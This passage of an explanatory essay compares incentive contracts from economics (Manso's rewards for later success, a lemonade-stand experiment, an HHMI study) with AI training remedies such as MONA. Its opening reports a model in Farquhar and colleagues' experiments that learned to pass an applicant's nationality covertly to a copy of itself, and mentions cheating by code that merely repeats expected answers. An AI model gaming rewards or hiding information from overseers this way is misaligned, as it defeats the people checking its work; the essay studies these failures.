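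The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results. They let an unchanging copy of the model finish each application and used the outcome as the approval, and the model learned to pass the applicant's nationality on to the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge a step by whether it seems useful, without seeing what happens when the agent continues. This also speeds up feedback, since nobody has to wait for the investment to produce results.

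These experiments were small and deliberately artificial. The language-model experiments had only two steps, and in the programming experiment the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

MONA's main limitation is that it rewards only investment that the overseer can recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it little approval, so a system trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Similarly, an agent gains nothing by building a reusable tool if the overseer doesn't see why it will be useful. If the overseer overvalues long documentation, the agent will write too much.

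A developer can ask better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes), to judge the steps. But those forecasters have their own incentive problem. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly forecast a high score and never mention the cheating.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that only repeats the expected answers. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future AI systems whose strategies people might not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

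### Tolerate early failure and reward later success

Exploration often fails at first, so rewarding early success can discourage it even when the agent's pay also depends on later results. Manso studies an agent who works for two periods and can use a known method, try a new one or shirk. The principal sees only whether the agent succeeds or fails in each period, and cannot pay the agent a negative wage.

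Suppose the known method succeeds half the time and costs the agent 1 each period. The new method costs 1.2, because it takes more thought. There is a 40% chance that the new method always succeeds, and otherwise it always fails. Shirking costs nothing and always fails.

If the agent uses the known method twice, he gets one success on average. If he tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the known one, he averages 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 successes. If he earns 2 for each success, the known method just covers his costs. Exploring earns him 2.2 on average but costs him 2.28, so he does not explore.

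The table compares this pay with Manso's cheapest contract for exploration.

| Results in the two periods | 2 for each success | Contract for exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 4 | 4.2 |
| Success, then failure | 2 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 2 | 2 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0 |

Under the new contract, exploring just covers the agent's costs, while using the known method twice leaves him 0.45 short. The main change is that the agent earns nothing for an early success followed by a failure. An early success is more likely with the known method, so paying for it would favour that method. Two successes in a row are a better sign that the agent explored. On average, the contract costs the principal 0.28 more and brings 0.1 more successes, so it is worthwhile if a success is worth more than 2.8.

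In this example, exploring the new method makes two successes 1.6 times as likely as using the known one, but makes failure in the first period only 1.2 times as likely, so rewarding two successes is the better way to encourage exploration. If the new method had only a 25% chance of working, early failure would be the stronger sign of exploration, and the principal might have to pay for it. But that payment would also attract shirkers, so the principal would have to combine it with a reward for later success.

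This contract works only if the principal commits to it in advance. If the principal instead offers a new contract each period, paying for success in the first period encourages the known method and paying for failure encourages shirking, so no sequence of one-period contracts can make the agent explore in this example. Threatening to dismiss the agent after an early failure has mixed effects in general, because it discourages shirking but also makes the known method safer for the agent.

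In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory with 379 people. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price.

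The researchers randomly assigned three kinds of pay. One group earned a fixed wage, another earned half of all its profits, and a third earned half of its profits from only the last ten periods. The table shows the results.

| Pay | At the best location in the final period | Away from the business district in the first ten periods | Average profit per period (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 |
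| Half of all profits | 40% | 51% | 96 |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | Over 80% | 82% | 111 |

People whose early profits did not count toward their pay explored the most and made the highest profits over the whole experiment, although their average pay was lower. Those paid a share of all profits had the same 20 periods in which to benefit from a discovery, so a long horizon alone was not enough to make people explore as much. Risk aversion may explain part of the difference, since the more risk-averse people among those who shared in all profits were less likely to find the best location.

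The fixed wage also did better than a share of all profits, though the difference in location was significant only at the 10% level. This gives some support for weakening incentives. But people on the fixed wage spent less time on their decisions, and only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on late profits.

Two further groups had the same late-profit contract, but their game would end after ten periods if their early profits were too low. In one of these groups, anyone whose game ended early received 250 francs. Among those who continued, 65% of the group with this payment finished at the best location, compared with 45% of the group without it. These figures leave out the people whose game ended early, and the payment's benefit was not statistically significant when the analysis included everyone.

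Real research takes much longer. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American research organisation that tolerates early failure, with scientists who had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog, the study followed 73 scientists who received HHMI support between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects.

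They tracked the HHMI scientists' work until 2006, counting papers that were among the most cited in their field and treating new keywords as a sign of new topics. Manso cites the study as showing that tolerance for early failure and long evaluation periods encourage creativity. But HHMI chose whom to support, so its scientists may have been more promising in ways their earlier records did not show. The laboratory experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, though it is less like the work that employers and funders care about.

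In AI training, the closest counterpart is to score only the later attempts at a task. Much of Manso's contract exists to prevent shirking and to compensate the agent for effort, which matter little in training. But the results on early termination suggest that if a training task ends at the first serious mistake, the reward cannot encourage exploration, because the AI model never gets to use what the mistake revealed.

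### Which remedy fits?

| Remedy | Conditions in which it fits | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the incentive | The agent does plenty of useful work without a reward | Stop early or stay close to earlier behaviour |
| Separate the tasks | One agent can do each task without undoing the other's work | Train a separate AI model for each task |
| Restrict competing activities | Performance is hard to measure and a ban is easy to enforce | Remove some options or reserve steps for unscored work |
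| Lengthen the horizon or transfer ownership | Later results are not too noisy and depend largely on the agent | Score several attempts together, with a grader that is hard to fool |
| Use judgement | A fair and well-informed overseer can recognise good investment | Reward each step by its expected future value |
| Tolerate early failure and reward later success | Early results matter less than what the agent learns, and the principal can keep a promise | Score only the later attempts |
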